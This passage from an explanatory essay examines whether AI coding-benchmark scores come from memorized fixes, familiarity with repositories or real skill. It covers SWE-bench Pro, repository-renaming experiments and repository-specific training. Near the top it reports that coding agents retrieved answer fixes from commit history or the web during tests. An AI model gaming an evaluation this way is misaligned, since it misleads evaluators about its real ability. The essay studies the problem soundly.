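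Deng and colleagues say the gap highlights how difficult enterprise codebases are to navigate. The leaderboard page presents it as evidence that unseen code gives a more realistic measure of generalization. The scores are consistent with both explanations, the difficulty of the code and its absence from training.

Differences between models are more informative, because every model attempted the same two sets of tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 points lower on the commercial set, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.8 points lower. A general difference in difficulty between the sets doesn't easily explain this gap. GPT-5.4 may have benefited more from knowing the public repositories, or Opus 4.6 may be better at the kinds of work startups do. The gap is only just large enough to rule out chance.

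Models may have passed some tasks by looking up the fix rather than remembering it, because SWE-bench Pro's copies of the repositories, like SWE-bench's, included the full commit history. Morph describes a March 2026 bug report about mini-swe-agent, the agent program used for all four 2026 results in the table. The person who filed it found that Claude Opus 4.6 had looked up the fix on 21 of 100 tasks. The program's maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale hasn't said which version it used for its leaderboard runs.

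Hyrax (2026), a vendor blog, reports a larger test by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. In 63% of its successful attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix from the commit history or the web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. An agent can find a fix on the web only if the fix is public, so looking up answers could by itself produce a gap between public and commercial scores as large as the one in the table.

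In Cursor's results, passes with a retrieved fix account for about 55 of the 87.1 points, yet the score fell by only 14 points once the agent could no longer retrieve fixes. If sealing the history changed nothing else, the model could have resolved roughly three quarters of those tasks without the lookup. The same may well be true of recall, so evidence that a model remembers the fixes for half of a benchmark wouldn't mean that half its score depends on remembering them. Some passes in the sealed run could themselves be due to recall, though.

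The held-out set could separate the effect of knowing public code from the effect of having seen the benchmark, which the other sets leave mixed. Its repositories are public, like those of the public set, but nobody has published its tasks. Knowledge of public code should help about equally on both sets, so a model that scored much higher on the public set would probably have learned from copies of the benchmark. But Scale Labs says it won't publish held-out results on its leaderboards.

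### Why a harder benchmark doesn't measure memorization

When SWE-bench Pro came out, the best models scored over 70% on Verified and about 23% on Pro's public set. Deng and colleagues built Pro to be harder, so the difference of nearly 50 points doesn't measure how much of the Verified score came from memory. They excluded fixes of ten lines or fewer, and the average gold patch edits 107 lines across four files. In Verified, 161 of the 500 fixes change only one or two lines.

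The limits on steps and spending also affected scores. GPT-5 scored 25.9% on the public set with limits of 50 steps and $2 per task, and 41.8% with the looser limits.

Scores also depend on how much information the tasks give. Each task comes with a description of the problem, a list of requirements and, where the tests need them, the names of functions to create. When Deng and colleagues left only the description, GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%. The models, the code and the fixes were the same, so the models' training data did not cause these drops of 14 to 18 points. The drops are larger than nearly every gap between the public and commercial sets.

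OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, audited the public set and found that many tasks are faulty even with the extra information. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the set) to be broken. Separately, five software engineers examined each of the 286 and judged 249 (34.1% of the set) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the set is broken.

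Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them. Tests that demand unstated details, and prompts that omit or contradict what the tests check, make correct solutions fail. Tests that barely check the requested feature let incomplete solutions pass, and the engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. A low or high score on SWE-bench Pro could therefore result from these faults, regardless of what the model remembers.

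By the time OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise probably comes from more generous run settings, because 23.3% matches GPT-5's score at medium effort under the 50-step limit. Better models must account for some of the rest, and lookup or recall may too. If the original 50-point drop had measured memorization, most of that effect would have disappeared within a year.

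Scale released a revised public set of 642 tasks in September 2026. On Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them and Gemini 4 Argon 99.2%. Models have gone from solving a quarter of the original tasks to solving nearly all of the revised ones. The original tasks have been public since September 2025, so we can't tell from the scores how much of this improvement is skill.

### What new tasks can still rule out

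Someone who favors dated tasks could accept all of this and still argue that the tasks are useful whatever the size of the drop, because a model can't have memorized a fix that the maintainers wrote after its training ended. The December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 resolved 21.9% of SWE-rebench's tasks from spring 2025, and it couldn't have remembered the merged fix for any of them. These tasks may be harder than Verified's, but passing one shows that the model didn't recall the merged fix, which passing a Verified task doesn't show.

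This reply is right if the agent cannot look up the fix during the test, the issue does not contain the solution, and nobody published a working fix earlier (Parth Patil had done so for Django's `edit_only` mode). The argument also covers only recall, so a high score on new Django issues could still depend heavily on familiarity with Django.

The more serious limit is that tasks are new only to models whose training data predates them. Every issue in the first release of SWE-bench-Live dates from April 2025 or earlier, so training data that extends into 2026 may include all the fixes. A benchmark of this kind needs fresh tasks for each generation of models, but then a newer model's higher score might mean only that the new batch is easier. Running the older models on the new batch as well, as Badertdinov and colleagues did, mostly solves this problem, as long as the older models remain available.

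Some benchmarks are designed not to depend on dates. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 newly written tasks in 91 open-source repositories. Its reference solutions are also new, and the projects never merged them, so they don't appear in later versions of the code. A model can still benefit from familiarity with each repository, but it can't learn the answer from the project's history. This protection lasts only as long as the solutions stay out of training data. Private code carries a milder version of the same risk, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the code to the company that runs it. Deng and colleagues analyzed the models' failures only on the public set, to avoid leaking the commercial tasks.

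For the strongest models, most of the four-cell table is still empty. Claude Opus 5 scores 97.0% on Verified and 99.4% on the revised SWE-bench Pro, but the fixes in both benchmarks were public by September 2025. Morph found no score for it on the commercial set. The commercial set does provide scores on unfamiliar code for some earlier models, but nobody has published them separately for older and newer fixes. That split would show how much difficulty changes over time in code where the model can't have memorized any fixes.

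## What happens when a familiar repository is renamed and rearranged?

Differences in a model's scores between old and new issues, or between Django and a startup's code, are hard to interpret because the tasks differ in more than age or fame. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the model the same task twice, once in the original repository and once in a copy that changes the names and layout the model may remember. The bug, the tests and the behavior of the code stay the same.

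In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues rename and rearrange the repositories in SWE-bench Verified with a system called SchrodingerRepo. The system makes these changes when an agent starts a task and can make different ones each time, so no single altered copy can become as familiar as the original.

### Four layers of disguise

SchrodingerRepo makes four changes, which the researchers tested separately and together:

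- A language model rewords the issue, and another model checks that the new text still contains everything a solver needs.
- A translator gives new names to the project's files, classes and functions.
- Functions and classes appear in a different order within their files.
- An AI agent rewrites the code near the fault in a different form, without fixing the bug.

Renaming is the most elaborate change. The system collects the project's own names, leaving out Python's built-in functions and anything from other libraries. It splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently, so if `Query` becomes `Ledger` in one name, it does so in all of them. The paper's examples from Django include these:

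| Django's name | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| `QuerySet` | `LedgerSuite` |
| `django/db/models/base.py` | `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/anchor.py` |
| `get_%s_display` | `render_%s_label` |

The files on disk keep their real names, because a two-way translator sits between the agent and the computer. When the agent asks to open `anchor.py`, the translator opens `base.py` and shows its contents with the new names. It also translates the issue text and the output of any program the agent runs, and it changes the names in the agent's commands and edits back to Django's real ones.

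Reordering is simpler, but Python limits it. A class that inherits from another must come after it in the file, so the system shuffles only definitions that don't depend on each other in this way. To save computing time, the researchers reordered and rewrote code only in files that the gold patch changes. These two changes might have larger effects if applied to the whole repository.

Reordering or rewriting code can accidentally fix the bug or break something else, so the researchers ran the benchmark's own tests on each altered version. They kept a version only if the fail-to-pass tests still failed, which showed that the bug remained, and the pass-to-pass tests still passed, which showed that nothing else the tests cover had changed.

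Renaming does not change the files themselves, so the risk in that step is a translation error. The translator records which substitutions the agent has seen and reverses only those. An engineer also reviewed the reworded issues, and reviewers examined 100 random tasks for each of the four changes. When the agent finishes, the system compares the resulting code with the original project and scores the difference with the usual tests.

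### What the models already remembered

Before renaming or rearranging anything, Chen and colleagues used their piece-by-piece questioning to test what the models remembered. Experts classified the strongest evidence of recall for each task as nothing specific, the affected files or symbols, the logic of the repair, or actual content from the patch or tests.

For every model, more than 65% of the 500 tasks (over 325) showed clear evidence of leakage, and in more than 18% (over 90) the leakage reached the level of patch or test content.

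The 65% figure apparently includes tasks for which a model recalled only a file or symbol, which ordinary familiarity with Django can explain. The 18% figure is better evidence of fix recall, but it may be somewhat too high because a good programmer could work out some details of a patch from half an issue, especially for a one-line fix.

### What the disguise cost

These are the resolution rates of the three models that took all 500 tasks, averaged over three different disguises:

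| Version of the tasks | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names changed | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code near the fault rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3%. Across the models, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points under the full disguise. But Gemini was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its 14.4-point drop isn't comparable with the other results. Testing it on the remaining 200 tasks would have been useful, because a much smaller drop there would have linked the decline to what the model had memorized.

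Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, while rewording the issue had almost no effect. DeepSeek lost 6 points from renaming, and the other three changes added nothing to that loss. GPT-5.4-mini lost 6.4 points from renaming alone and 11.2 from all four changes together.

The three models in the table kept between 76% and 92% of their original resolution rates after the repositories were renamed and rearranged. Their losses of 6 to 11 percentage points are well below the 18% of tasks for which they could recall patch or test content. Either the models could often still recall that content after the changes, or they could solve many of those tasks without it. The second explanation is plausible because many SWE-bench issues contain their own solution.

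The disguise had a much larger effect on how many actions the agents took. GPT-5.1 went from an average of 20 actions per task to 33, GPT-5.4-mini from 11 to 20, and DeepSeek from 46 to 100. More than 80% of the extra actions were exploration, meaning moving around the repository, searching, reading, and running small pieces of code to see what they do. Agents explore a lot on any task, so the percentage alone isn't very informative. Exploration accounted for about 7 of GPT-5.4-mini's 9 extra actions and about 45 of DeepSeek's 54.

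The paper examines one task, django-11999, in detail. If a field in a Django model has a fixed list of choices, Django automatically creates a method that returns the readable label for the current choice. For a field called `foo`, the method is `get_foo_display()`. In the issue, a user reports that Django's method overwrites one that the developer has written by hand.

With the original names, the agent listed the repository and immediately searched for `get_.*_display` under `django/db/models/`. In one of the two files returned, it saw that Django installs its method without checking whether one already exists. The fix is to add that check. The run took 37 actions.

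In the disguised repository, the agent first listed directories and Python files, then searched the source code and tests. It eventually found the same logic under the name `render_%s_label`. It then inspected the surrounding code, tests and configuration files, and built a small example to confirm its diagnosis. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions.

The limit was 250 actions, so a slightly longer search would have failed. An agent can therefore lose tasks simply because it no longer knows where to look. The limit doesn't explain GPT-5.4-mini's 11.2-point drop, since it averaged only 20 actions on the disguised tasks and rarely came near 250. It seems to have stopped searching too early. DeepSeek explored far more and lost about half as much.

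### Would a disguise slow anyone down?

Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of familiar cues. But renaming and rearranging the code might also make it harder for someone who has never seen it. A newcomer can infer from the name `QuerySet` that the object has something to do with database queries, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting.

People rely on names to understand code. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to work out what six functions did, with variables that either kept their original names or were renamed to single letters. The original names made the developers significantly faster on three of the functions. The other three had poor original names, and Avidan's thesis on the experiment reports that misleading names were worse than meaningless letters. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names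 Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018) found that 88 Java developers located a defect about 14% faster when the names were descriptive. The benefit was clear for experienced developers but not for less experienced ones.

None of these experiments renamed a project that the developers already knew. A Django maintainer faced with `storage_engine/object_models` would be slower than usual even if the new names were as good as the old ones, because the maintainer would no longer know where anything was. That slowdown wouldn't show that the maintainer had memorized any fixes.

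How much renaming hurts a language model's performance depends on the new names. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested models on predicting the output of programs, which in principle shouldn't depend on names. On one set of programs, DeepSeek V3 was right 90.0% of the time with the original names and 89.8% with words from unrelated fields such as medicine, but only 69.3% with names that were hard to tell apart, such as long rows of near-identical characters. SchrodingerRepo uses ordinary words, so its names are at least easy to tell apart. But on a different set of programs, GPT-4o lost about 11 points even with words from unrelated fields.

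Changing a repository's layout can also lower resolution rates substantially, even when the program still does the same thing. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered SWE-bench Verified in three ways. They routed each import (a line that brings in code from elsewhere) through a chain of four extra files. They moved the file containing the bug and placed slightly altered copies nearby as decoys. They also moved fixed values out of the code into separate data files. The average resolution rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2.

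That drop is larger than any in SchrodingerRepo, but it is poor evidence of memorization, because the decoys and detours would slow down any developer. Li and colleagues instead use it to argue that agents are bad at piecing together information from many files. In a follow-up test, GPT-5 had to restore a missing link in one of the import chains and succeeded on 11% of tasks. When it was given a short description of the altered structure, which helped roughly as much as knowing the repository would have, it succeeded on 82%.

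### The control on newer tasks

Chen and colleagues tested whether SchrodingerRepo makes tasks inherently harder by running GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from the March 2026 batch of SWE-rebench. The issues all appeared after the model's release, so it couldn't have learned the fixes in training.

| GPT-5.4-mini | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, resolution rate | 46.8% | 35.6% |
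| Newer tasks, resolution rate | 17.27% | 17.27% |
| SWE-bench Verified, actions per task | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| Newer tasks, actions per task | 15.8 | 17.1 |

The resolution rate on the newer tasks didn't change. Chen and colleagues conclude that renaming and rearranging the repository removes familiar cues rather than making the tasks harder.

But 17.27% of 110 tasks is only 19 tasks. On Verified, this model solved 24% fewer tasks when the repositories were disguised, and the same proportional loss here would be four or five tasks. Chance could hide much of that loss, because if eight tasks switched between pass and fail for unrelated reasons, the total would typically shift by about three in either direction. The control makes a loss of the full 11.2 points on new tasks unlikely, since that would have meant losing 12 of the 19 successes, but it can't rule out a loss of 4 points.

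The number of actions is better evidence because all 110 tasks contribute to it, not just the 19 that the model solved. Actions rose by 76% on Verified but only 8% on the newer tasks. If the new names were just confusing, they should have added more actions on the newer tasks too. The low success rate weakens this evidence as well, though, because the model failed more than four fifths of these tasks after about 16 actions, and an agent that gives up early on a hard task may do so whatever the files are called. The control also covers only one model. DeepSeek, whose actions more than doubled on Verified, would have been a useful second case.

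De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, made a similar comparison with Java bugs. They replaced names in the code with synonyms and rewrote small structures, for example by turning one kind of loop into another. On a well-known older collection of bugs, all seven models' success rates fell by 4 to 16 points. On bugs from 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did slightly better after the changes, while GPT-4o-mini fell by 8.7 points.

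These results agree with SchrodingerRepo's control, but the newer collection is again small, with 15 to 37 usable bugs per model. The researchers also counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in their original form. Some of those fixes were lucky, so success rates would probably have fallen a little on a second attempt even without any changes. But this bias affects both collections, and success rates on the newer one didn't fall for two of the three models.

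For four open models, De Koning and colleagues could also check how well each model knew the original file. They used the negative log-likelihood,

$$\text{NLL} = -\log p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the next piece of text, based on everything before it. A piece that the model considers 90% likely scores about 0.1, and one that it considers 1% likely scores 4.6. A file with a low average therefore contains few surprises for the model. Success rates fell most on the files with the lowest averages, as we would expect if the changes took away something that the models knew. But the measure covers the whole file rather than the fix, so it could reflect familiarity as easily as recall.

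Renaming alone rarely hurt the models' performance in the Java experiment, but it caused most of the decline in performance in SchrodingerRepo. One likely reason is that the Java models were given the faulty function and didn't have to look for it. If so, names matter mainly because they help an agent find the relevant code. The Java renaming was also much milder because it left file and folder names unchanged.

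### Familiarity or recall?

Even if renaming and rearranging a repository made the task no harder in itself, it would remove the cues for familiarity and for fix recall at the same time. Le and colleagues provide some direct evidence that familiar names can prompt a model to recall an answer instead of working it out. They gave models programs from a public collection with new inputs, chosen so that the correct outputs differed from the published ones. With the original names, GPT-4o gave the published output, which was now wrong, in 13 cases. After renaming, it did so in 5 cases or 2, depending on the kind of names.

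Recalling a memorized fix might depend on names in the same way. If a model has learned that a certain check follows a certain line in Django's login function, it may not produce the check when every name in that line has been changed.

When an agent submits the same patch after a much longer search, as on django-11999, the natural explanation is that it lost its familiarity with the repository and no longer knew where to look, though it could still produce the fix. It might still have recalled the fix, because the disguise leaves the structure of the code and the names of outside libraries intact, and these might eventually have led it to recognize Django. A failed task is harder to interpret, because the agent may have failed to find the right code, or it may never have known how to fix the bug without remembering the answer.

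Questions about code test familiarity more cleanly because there is no fix to recall. Chen and colleagues asked two models 144 questions about three other projects, both in their original form and renamed and rearranged. DeepSeek's score barely changed, from 73.0 to 72.4 out of 100, but it needed 43% more actions. GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 70.4 to 65.7 and used 18% more actions. The new names themselves may explain some of the lower scores and extra actions, but forgotten fixes cannot. Action counts can therefore reveal a loss of familiarity that barely shows in the scores. If that is right, training a model on a single repository should shorten its searches.

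Action counts can only be compared within one model, because DeepSeek uses about four times as many actions as GPT-5.4-mini on the same original tasks. The counts also include failed runs, and a lost agent may keep going until it reaches the limit. The best measure would be how many actions the disguise adds on tasks that the agent solves both with and without it.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-QA-Bench*, approach the problem from another direction, by removing the documentation and keeping the names. They wrote questions about ten of the twelve SWE-bench projects and asked each one under three conditions. The model had no access to the repository, or the code with all comments and documentation removed, or the complete repository. GPT-5.4 graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and specificity, and the three grades together give a score from 0 to 1. The averages for four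 models were:

| Questions | No repository | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528 that the code can answer | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
| 100 that need the documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

The scores in the first column come largely from familiarity, because the questions are about how a project works rather than how somebody fixed a bug. But they don't mean that the models knew half the answers, because a confident guess that mentions plausible files and functions gets marks for specificity even when it is partly wrong. Without the repository, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.05 out of 5 for specificity on the documentation questions but only 3.05 for accuracy. The same kind of questions about a private project would show how much a model can score by guessing.

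Zhang and colleagues treat the gain from the first column to the second as the contribution of reading code, beyond what the models had memorized. But memory may contribute to that gain too, because a model that can see the code may also use what it remembers to find the right file quickly. Removing the documentation from the repository doesn't erase what the models remember of it, so the small benefit of having it might mean that the code is clear enough without it, or that the models remember much of what it contains. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining names carry meaning, and leave a version with replaced names to future work.

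On questions that the code can answer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lowest without the repository, at 0.442, compared with 0.560 for Claude Opus 4.6. With the code, the two scored almost the same, at 0.892 and 0.891. Thorough exploration can apparently make up for starting with less knowledge of the repository, which is consistent with the small loss another DeepSeek model showed when the repository was renamed and rearranged.

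### Rewriting issues as everyday requests

Rewriting an issue leaves the repository as familiar as before, so it can test recall more or less separately from familiarity. If a model recognizes an issue by its wording, rewording it should lower the model's score. If the model remembers the fix, it should still be able to solve the issue with less information.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro in the style of requests that developers actually send to coding agents. Real requests are often as short as "this crashes on empty input—fix it." About 88% of them describe only the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues. An earlier project, *Saving SWE-Bench*, also turned issues into user-style requests but changed several features of each at once, whereas *RealSWE* changed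 style and content separately.

Realistic requests lowered the resolution rates of all seven models, by 6.4 points on average. Their casual style accounted for almost none of the drop. In a closer test of four models, restyling bug reports without removing information changed the average score by 0.0 points, and restyling feature requests lowered the score by 1.8 points, which could be chance. This agrees with the small effect of rewording in SchrodingerRepo. The models evidently don't depend on the exact wording of an issue, but they might still recognize it by its error messages, code and file paths, which the restyled versions keep.

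Removing the desired behavior from bug reports lowered the four models' scores by 8 points on average, or about 15 of the 192 bug fixes. A model that remembered a fix well enough to reproduce it would already know the desired behavior, so the models probably had no usable memory of the fixes they lost. The drop doesn't show whether they remembered the fixes for tasks they still solved. Separate results for Verified and Pro would help show whether recall supplied the missing information. The fixes in Verified have been public for longer, so a smaller loss there would suggest that it did.

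The agents took only 1.8% more steps on the realistic requests, even though they solved fewer tasks, whereas renaming the repository increased actions by 33% to 112%. This supports treating a longer search as a sign that the repository has become unfamiliar to the agent, and not just that the task is harder. A result from SchrodingerRepo fits this interpretation less well, because rewording the issue alone increased DeepSeek-v4-Flash's actions by a third. The same model took barely more steps in Kim and colleagues' test. SchrodingerRepo's rewording can drop names that aren't strictly necessary for the task, so it may have removed words the agent would otherwise have searched for.

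## What happens when a model is taught a repository but not its fixes?

Renaming a repository removes both a model's familiarity with it and the cues for recalling its fixes. Training can in principle separate familiarity from recall, because the training data can include a project's code but leave out the fixes used in the test. If the model then resolves more of that project's issues, familiarity is the likely reason. Two research groups published experiments like this in January 2026, and several others have given agents the same kind of knowledge in written notes.

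### Four kinds of exercise in one project

Peng, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Spot*, trained a small open model with 4 billion parameters to specialize in one project at a time. The training used only material from before the end of 2020. The test used 231 later issues from seven of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. (The full benchmark also has 231 Django tasks, which is a coincidence.)

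In pilot experiments, simply training the model further on a project's source files brought negligible gains. Peng and colleagues therefore had a much larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, work through exercises as an agent, and they trained the small model on records of these work sessions. The exercises came in four kinds:

- The agent explores the code around a file, class or function, then writes a report on what it does, why it has this design and how it connects to the rest of the project.
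- The agent rewrites a function or class that the researchers have deleted. They preferred ones that call code in other files, so that the agent has to look around first.
- The agent fixes an old bug. To set this up, another agent undoes the changes from an earlier pull request, which brings the bug back.
- The agent writes fail-to-pass tests for the same old bugs.

For comparison, they trained the same base model on the same number of sessions of fixing invented bugs in other projects. With 8,000 sessions each, the specialists resolved 19.34% of the test issues and the general model resolved 14.86%. On Django alone, the specialist resolved 24.29% and the general model 17.51%.

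Peng and colleagues give no error margins. Their percentages imply that the test had 118 Django issues, of which the Django specialist resolved about 29 and the general model about 21. Chance could produce a difference of eight issues, though not easily. Specialists also did better at writing tests for Django bugs (11.01% versus 4.09%) and at adding features to sympy (4.84% versus 2.15%), which makes chance a less likely explanation.

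Across all seven projects, the specialists resolved about ten more issues than the general model, but eight of those were in Django. If the paper's tables describe the same runs, the specialists for the four smallest projects did slightly worse than the general model, resolving about 7% of 59 issues compared with 9%.

The two sets of sessions also differed in more than the project. The specialists practiced four kinds of exercise and the general model only bug fixing, so variety might have helped as much as familiarity. The Django specialist's results on other projects are useful here:

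| Training sessions | Django (118 issues) | matplotlib (32) | sympy (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other projects | 17.51% | 11.46% | 21.21% |
| Django only | 24.29% | 9.38% | 9.09% |
| The tested project only | 24.29% | 19.79% | 25.76% |

The Django specialist did worse than the general model on both matplotlib and sympy, resolving two of the 22 sympy issues where the general model resolved almost five. If variety had been the main cause, the specialist should have done better on these projects too. The sample is tiny, but it shows no general advantage. The Django sessions did teach some transferable skill, since the base model resolved only 3.32% of the issues across the seven projects before this training.

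### More than knowing where to look

The Django specialist might have done better simply because it knew which file to open. To test this, Peng and colleagues added the names of the files and functions changed by the gold patch to the prompt. These are the Django results:

| Model | Issue only | Issue and location of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 3.95% | 5.37% |
| Trained on other projects | 17.51% | 19.21% |
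| Trained on Django | 24.29% | 23.45% |

The hint added 1.7 points to the general model's score, closing a quarter of its gap with the specialist. It didn't help the specialist, which apparently had little trouble finding the right place already. Even without the hint, the specialist outscored the general model with it, so the training must have taught the specialist more than where to look.

The rest could be knowledge of how Django's parts behave, how to run its tests or what a change is likely to break. Some of it could still be navigation, because a developer who knows which function to change may also need to find the code that calls it.

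Peng and colleagues argue that the specialist acquired deep knowledge of the project and not just its coding style. Their evidence is that LoRA, a training method that updated only about 5% of the model's parameters, reached 17.23% on Django. This is weak evidence, because LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full training, and the paper lists only one rate. Questions about how the projects work are a better test. The specialists averaged 78.05 out of 100 on these, compared with 61.79 for the base model.

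The Django specialist also had shorter work sessions than the general model, as the renaming experiments would lead us to expect. It took an average of 32 turns per issue, 23% fewer than the general model's 42. But both models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, which the base model didn't do, so some of the reduction may come from the specialist getting stuck less often rather than searching less.

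### Eight thousand sessions from Django

Shen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a student model eight times as large, Qwen 3-32B. The teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters.

Their method, SERA, needs no tests or real bugs. The researchers pick a random function and tell the teacher model, vaguely, that the function has some kind of problem, such as unclear code. The teacher explores the project, makes a change, and describes it in the style of a pull request. In a second session, the teacher gets only that description and tries to make the same change. The researchers keep the second session if it reproduces at least half of the changed lines. The student model trained on 5,000 first sessions and 3,000 second sessions, all from one project, at a cost of about $1,300.

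The results below are averages over three runs, with standard deviations:

| Model | Django (231 issues) | sympy (75) | Sphinx (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, as reported | 52.23% ± 1.64 | 51.11% ± 1.54 | 37.14% ± 6.95 |
| Specialist, first sessions unfiltered | 49.93% ± 1.64 | 46.67% ± 2.67 | 32.29% ± 1.94 |
| Student trained on 10,000 general sessions | 45.60% ± 0.90 | 48.89% ± 0.77 | No result |
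| Teacher | 51.20% ± 1.80 | 48.89% ± 3.08 | 43.51% ± 0.58 |

On Django, the specialist matched its teacher. The student trained on general data didn't reach that level even with 16,000 sessions, twice as many as the specialist had. On Sphinx, the specialist scored more than six points below the teacher, but Sphinx has only 44 issues, so a margin of 6.95 points is about three issues.

The second row is included because the reported scores are slightly inflated. Shen and colleagues tried three ways of filtering out sessions with very long edits or tool outputs, then reported whichever scored best for each project on the test issues themselves. Without filtering, the Django specialist still beat the general model by 4.3 points, but the sympy specialist scored 2.2 points below the general model. So there is good evidence that specialization helped on Django, but it is doubtful that it helped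 on sympy.

Shen and colleagues have high confidence that specialized data works better than general data, but low confidence that the student matched its teacher. The match also depends on the context limit, which was 32,000 tokens for all the scores above. With twice that limit, the teacher scored 58.58% on Django and the student 56.56%, and the teacher led by 8 points on sympy. The student was at a disadvantage in the longer test because it had trained only on the shorter length.

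### Could the fixes have got in anyway?

Neither group trained its models on the test issues, but the fixes could have reached the models indirectly. This is most serious where only the specialist was exposed to them, because part of the difference between its score and the general model's would then come from recalling fixes.

| Possible source of the fixes | SWE-Spot | SERA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's earlier training on public code | Same base model for specialist and general model | Same base model for specialist and general model |
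| Teacher's knowledge of later versions | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Project code newer than the test issue | Excluded by the 2020 cutoff | Not controlled |
| Test issues used as format examples | None reported | Not fully controlled |

Both students began as Qwen 3 models, which had almost certainly trained on Django, sympy and Sphinx. The specialist and the general model therefore started with the same memorized material. The comparison between them fails only if training the specialist on Django made that material easier to retrieve, which neither study can rule out. This seems less likely in SWE-Spot, because a model with 4 billion parameters has limited capacity to memorize individual fixes. SERA's comparison with its teacher lacks a shared starting point, because the student and teacher are different models.

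A more serious concern is that the teachers may have passed on later fixes. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and its training data covers Django's development after 2020. When it rewrote a function deleted from the old code, it could have reproduced a later version that included a fix from 2022, and the small model would have learned that fix. The general model's sessions came from other projects, so they gave it no similar help with Django.

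Peng and colleagues also trained versions of the Django specialist that each left out one of the four kinds of exercise, which provides a partial check for leaks. Without the rewriting exercises, where a leak seems most likely, the score fell from 24.29% to 20.62%, still above the general model's 17.51%. The score fell most, to 16.10%, without the test-writing exercises. Those exercises cover bugs that Django had fixed by 2020, so the teacher had little reason to draw on later code. These results are mildly reassuring, although each version also had a quarter fewer sessions and the differences amount to a few issues. Testing on Django issues newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro would settle the question.

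SERA's training code can be newer than the test issues, a leak that SWE-Spot avoids. Shen and colleagues took the code from five evenly spaced points in the period the test issues cover, so a session that opened an already corrected file would have shown the student the fix. They released all the sessions, so anyone could search them for the corrected lines and compare the specialist's scores on issues whose fixes do and don't appear there.

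SERA's teacher also saw test issues directly, because its prompt for describing an invented change included an example from SWE-bench Verified to show the format. The teacher could have carried details from the example into the description, though a description of a bug is much less useful than its fix. The team used the same procedure for its general data, but this doesn't balance the comparison because the two models trained on different types of session. All 10,000 of the general model's sessions were first attempts, which take place before the teacher writes any description.

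SWE-Spot is therefore cleaner evidence than SERA that familiarity with a repository raises scores even when the model hasn't been taught the fixes, and its gain of 6.8 points on Django is the better estimate of that effect. SERA's gain of 4.3 to 6.6 points is similar, but an unknown part of it may come from recalling fixes.

### Would a frontier model gain as much?

Peng and colleagues deliberately chose a small model. They argue that frontier models can make up for missing knowledge by searching, experimenting and correcting themselves, while small models can't do this reliably, so they must learn the project beforehand.

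The two experiments fit this argument. SWE-Spot's Django specialist resolved 39% more issues than its general counterpart, while SERA's larger specialist resolved 15% more. But the experiments differ in too many ways to compare model sizes fairly. SERA provides more direct evidence, since doubling the amount of text its teacher could take in raised the teacher's Django score by 7.4 points, slightly more than specialization added to the student's. This suggests that letting an agent read more can help it as much as specialized training helps a smaller one.

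So subtracting six or seven points from a frontier model's score is not a sound way to estimate its ability on unfamiliar code. Both experiments also added practice to models that already knew something about Django, so they measure the value of some extra familiarity, whereas $R_1 - R_0$ is the value of all of it. A frontier model may also have learned Django largely by reading its code, and reading code brought almost no benefit in SWE-Spot's pilot experiments. Nobody has published a similar experiment on a frontier model.

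### Knowledge supplied as notes

Developers can also give an agent knowledge of a project without training it. Many now keep an AGENTS.md file in the repository, with instructions for coding agents on where things are, how to run the tests and what to avoid.

Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, generated such notes automatically for all twelve SWE-bench projects. Each project's notes began as a summary of its structure and some generic advice. A model then invented ten bugs in the project, tried to fix them, judged its own attempts and edited the notes where they were inadequate. After three to five rounds, the notes for each project were about 2,750 characters long, less than a page.

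They tested the notes on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an inexpensive open model, in four separate trials:

| Notes | Resolution rate | Patches the tests could evaluate | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
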